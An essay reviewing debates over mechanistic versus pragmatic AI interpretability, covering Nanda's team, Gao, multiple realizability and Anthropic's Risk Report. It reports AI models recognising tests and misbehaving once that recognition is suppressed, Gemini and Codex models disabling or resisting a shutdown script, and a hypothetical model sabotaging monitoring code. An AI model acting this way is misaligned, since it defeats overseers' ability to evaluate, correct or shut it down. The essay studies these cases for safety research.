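In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the search for detailed mechanisms is a mistake. Scientists who study complex systems usually begin with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributed. For AI, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept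 such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.

Their main argument is that an advanced model's behavior is too complex to compress into a paragraph. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same work. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark from 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem long ago. A short explanation may cover typical cases, but it will leave out unusual ones, where the risks often lie.

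They also think the field has a poor record. A 2020 paper found that a popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after some of the network's layers were randomized. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

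How far we can compress an explanation depends on what we want it to explain. The compression argument is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but much weaker against short explanations of one thing a model does. CLIP's weights would fill many books, but one sentence is enough to explain why it mistook a labelled apple for a phone.

Unusual cases are a harder problem, since the omitted details often matter there. But representation engineering has the same problem. A direction in activation space that stands for honesty is also a very short summary of a large model, so it too could fail on an unusual input.

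In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers sceptics in general, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to explain.

This is a good reply to the comparison with the weather. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input with a single activation changed, which nobody can do with a storm. But it doesn't answer the argument about compression. A computer simulation of the atmosphere is also closed, deterministic and built by people, and forecasters still describe its results in terms of fronts and areas of low pressure. And although people design a network's architecture and training, they don't design the procedures that training produces.

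Potts is optimistic about using interpretability to make AI safer, but he agrees with the sceptics that it has not come close to doing so yet. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would for now rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

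The two sides are closer than the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article suggests. Researchers who use representation engineering also examine and change a network's internals. If a pattern spread across thousands of neurons can count as a part of a mechanism, as Levy and Bechtel's broad view might allow, the two sides disagree about how large the parts of an explanation should be.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

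In late 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gives two main examples to explain why.

One is a success at Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from the model's activations while it ran. The model apparently stopped treating the situation as a test, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests, and Nanda says the field's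 attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless here.

The method resembles representation engineering, so the example also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for larger patterns over circuits. But researchers still need some understanding of the mechanism. The direction that the researchers subtracted might also contain something related to good behaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Nanda's team doubts that this happened, but thinks researchers should check for it. Checking would require finding out what else the direction does inside the model.

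The other example is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. For the first half of 2024, the team mainly measured how accurately the features could reconstruct a model's activations, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this. The team made more progress once it asked what the features were useful for. The features helped researchers form hypotheses when they had no idea what was going on in a model, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

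The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as preventing future models from realising that they are in a test. It then chooses a measurable proxy task that researchers can attempt with current models and that should indicate progress towards the goal. A proxy task can also test understanding. For instance, researchers might use their explanation of a model to predict the effect of an intervention, then check the prediction.

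Some of this work doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one study, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. It might have been protecting itself or confused about which instruction to follow. Its written reasoning suggested confusion, so the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time.

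This is a good explanation of why Gemini disabled the script rather than complying, without referring to activations. But it may not apply to other models. Palisade, an organisation that studies AI risks, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team suggests that models trained mainly for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve. If so, the same behaviour has different causes in different models, and a fix for one may not work for another.

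### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, soon replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals only a little, so the programmer can easily form a false picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. He considers this knowledge more valuable than a fix that happens to work today, because future systems may be very different from current ones.

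Gao thinks progress has been faster than the critics suggest. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2022 had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

However, his team found these small circuits in new models that it trained from scratch with most of their connections kept at zero, not in GPT-2. Multiple realizability makes this a significant limitation, because a sparse model may do the same task by a different method from an ordinary one. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. He also says that every current interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise.

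One reader replied that no human could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer, which self-repair makes difficult in practice. The reader didn't see why Gao should call his approach ambitious instead of pragmatic if he would settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from simpler methods.

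Other critics of the change focus on what researchers might lose by working towards measurable tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that interpretability methods must now compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore the model's internals, and that only work that scores well will survive, even if it produces little understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what overall plan the pragmatic work is meant to serve. A full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, but it is hard to see how a collection of useful tools could do that.

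Nanda's team partly answers this by saying that it doesn't expect interpretability to solve safety by itself and wants ambitious work to continue as one approach among several. The warning about scores is still reasonable. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that could do very well on a test by noticing when a model openly writes that it is about to lie, yet miss every lie that matters. The team recommends checking regularly whether a proxy task still reflects the real goal.

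*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes using another AI to do the difficult work of understanding a model. In its system, Predictive Concept Decoders, one network compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second network uses only this list to predict what the model will do or to answer people's questions about it. The hope is that the interpreting AI will understand the model thoroughly, while people can read the list and check the answers.

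This avoids the problem that a complete explanation is too long for a human to grasp. But a network can predict behaviour from information that the model doesn't use, and several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. The post suggests also training the assistant to predict what happens when researchers change the model's internal states. Success at both tasks would be better evidence of understanding.

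Research of both kinds has continued in 2026. In January, the post *AlgZoo* presented networks that nobody had yet interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. In June, researchers reported on a workshop that applied statistical physics to ambitious interpretability. Others have worked to improve activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

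### Will the next model work the same way?

Multiple realizability also features in an argument that mechanisms are a poor basis for claims about AI safety:

1. To infer from today's mechanisms that AI systems will be safe, we have to assume that their structure will stay similar enough for the same techniques to keep working.
2. We also have to assume that this structure reliably predicts behaviour.
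3. But networks can produce the same behaviour by different internal routes, as self-repair shows.
4. So both assumptions are doubtful.

The third step doesn't refute the assumption about stable structure. A different mechanism *could* do the same job, but this doesn't mean next year's models will use one, just as we learn nothing about octopuses from the possibility of an android in pain. Whether mechanisms persist from one generation of models to the next is an empirical question, and the evidence that networks converge is mixed.

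Mamba gives some idea of what may happen when the architecture changes. Most language models are transformers, but this newer design has no explicit attention. It reads a text step by step and keeps updating an internal state. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that this computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they had to modify the existing tools for studying transformers before they could use them on Mamba. Researchers could benefit from the abstract similarity between the two designs only after somebody had discovered it and adapted the tools.

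The assumption that structure predicts behaviour contains two separate assumptions. The first is that a model's mechanism predicts how that model will behave on new inputs. A mechanism should be most useful here, because the model's weights don't change while it runs. Self-repair means that an account that omits the backup components will make wrong predictions, but researchers can correct it by describing more of the same mechanism. The second assumption is that one model's mechanism predicts how another model will behave. This is much riskier, and multiple realizability is a real objection to it.

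Changes outside the model can also make an interpretability method fail. Suppose researchers can reliably read a model's goals from its activations. A company then builds the model into an agent that writes its plan in a file and reads back one step at a time. The activations may contain only a small piece of the plan at any moment, so the researchers could miss the goal even though the weights are the same. They would have to examine the file as well as the model.

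One response is to look for principles that hold for any intelligent system, whatever its mechanism, but such principles can leave out details that matter. For example, quicksort and mergesort are two methods for sorting a list. On any ordinary computer, the typical number of steps for both grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the length of the list. Yet quicksort can finish sooner, because it takes better advantage of the fact that processors can read recently used data about 300 times faster than data in main memory. A theory of all possible AI systems may likewise leave out details that determine whether a particular one is safe.

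### Learning the rules from one chess set

McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that studying just one realizer of a function can be a good way to learn about the function, even if it can have many realizers. They accept that multiple realizability supports the ontological autonomy of psychology, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy, the claim that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying the brain.

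Their example is chess. People can play it with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer screen, so being a pawn can't be the same as having a certain shape. Someone who knows the rules and wants to use pawns better has no reason to examine what the pieces are made of, but that is because they know the rules, not because chess is multiply realizable.

Somebody who doesn't know the rules might have to work them out by watching a game. All the pieces in each player's front row have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move in the same way. The clue is useful even though a set made of coconuts might not have provided it. Psychologists are in a similar position, because they have to work out the rules of the mind, and facts about the brain may help.

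McGrath and Russin use this argument against Fodor and Pylyshyn's well-known 1988 claim that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic rules psychologists already studied, so psychologists had little to learn from them. The claim would be right if psychologists had specified the rules completely, as the inventors of a game do. But ideas such as executive function (roughly, the ability to plan and control one's own thinking) are still vague. If a network turns out to implement something like executive function, the details could show that it works differently than psychologists had assumed.

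They find the same assumption in Bechtel and Mundale, who rejected multiple realization partly because brain research has been so useful to psychology. If multiple realizability never implied that brain research was useless, its usefulness isn't evidence against multiple realization.

This argument gives interpretability researchers a good reason to study individual models. In the work on modular addition, they knew from the start that the networks were adding, so they could learn only how the networks did it. With emergent misalignment, they didn't know what training on insecure code had changed, and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o suggested that the training had changed the character the model was portraying. Details of one realizer thus suggested a function that Nadaf could then look for in a much smaller model.

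A single realizer can also be misleading. In most chess sets the king is the tallest piece, and someone who had seen only one set might conclude that the king's height matters. Watching a game played with coconuts as pieces would correct the mistake. Researchers can get clues about what a model is computing from its details, but they usually have to compare several models to learn which details are essential.

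### Matching the explanation to the purpose

Predicting what one model will do on untested inputs may require a fairly detailed description of its mechanism, as it did for XOR networks A and B at x = y = 0.5.

For networks this small, it would be easier to try the input. But nobody can try every text that a language model might receive, and some experiments would be dangerous, such as giving an agent control of a power station. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Finding the mechanism is most worthwhile when people can't try the inputs they care about or can't make the test realistic enough.

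A claim about many models needs a reason that applies to all of them. The proof that no threshold unit can compute XOR is the best example of such a reason. McCoy and colleagues' explanation of why language models struggle with unlikely answers is less certain, but it also covers many models because it relies on training they share. If nobody knows of a shared cause, finding the same mechanism in several models with different designs is better evidence than describing one model in more detail.

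Engineers who want to repair a model need a place to intervene, and they may find one without understanding much. Suppose network A loses its hidden unit h2 and gives 2 instead of 0 at (1, 1). An engineer could add a rule that changes any output of 2 to 0, which would make all four outputs correct. But at (1, 0.5), the original network gives 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, while the patched one gives 1.5. An engineer who knew what h2 did could have restored it and fixed both cases.

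Changing a language model's activations poses the same risk. Intervening on the false carrying feature in Llama could change the tens digit of an answer, although the model hardly used that feature to add. Successful control is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the normal mechanism, and they still need to test what else the change affects. Sometimes it is better to change something other than activations. Inoculation prompting prevents emergent misalignment by changing the training prompts, so developers don't have to locate anything inside the model.

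After an incident, people usually want to know why the model did one thing rather than another. Nanda imagines a model that introduces a serious security flaw into the code that monitors AI systems. The model may have been confused or may have done this on purpose, and the company should respond very differently in each case. To tell which happened, the company can look for evidence in the model's written reasoning, its behaviour after a change to the instructions, and its internal states, and it doesn't need a complete description of how the model writes code.

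### What safety arguments rest on now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what kinds of evidence a leading developer uses to argue that its models are safe enough. One of its main topics is whether a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to do serious damage, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them.

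*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post about the report, calls this the most important claim because several others depend on it. Anthropic reasons that it would probably have seen signs of severe misalignment if its models were severely misaligned. This argument is good only if the models can't hide the signs.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the probability that a model is misaligned before anyone tests it, and *d* the probability that the tests would detect misalignment if it were there. If the tests find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the probability that the model is misaligned is:

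p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%. If the tests would catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If they would catch only 10%, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%.

Internal evidence could be especially valuable here because it can increase *d*. The ordinary tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour, but the same tests found some after researchers interfered with the model's ability to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

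Anthropic also argues from its earlier, weaker models. It hadn't found severe and widespread misalignment in them, and it expects the newer models to be similar in this respect because it trained them in similar ways. This inference relies on a shared cause, the similar training, rather than a shared mechanism. It is reasonable but limited, and Anthropic itself warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

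In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that Anthropic is right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They describe the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

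A model that cannot do much harm could still have bad goals, so this reason for confidence does not show what the model is trying to do. The reason also gets weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues would presumably have had a better reason to agree if interpretability could already detect most model problems reliably, as Anthropic hopes it will by 2027.
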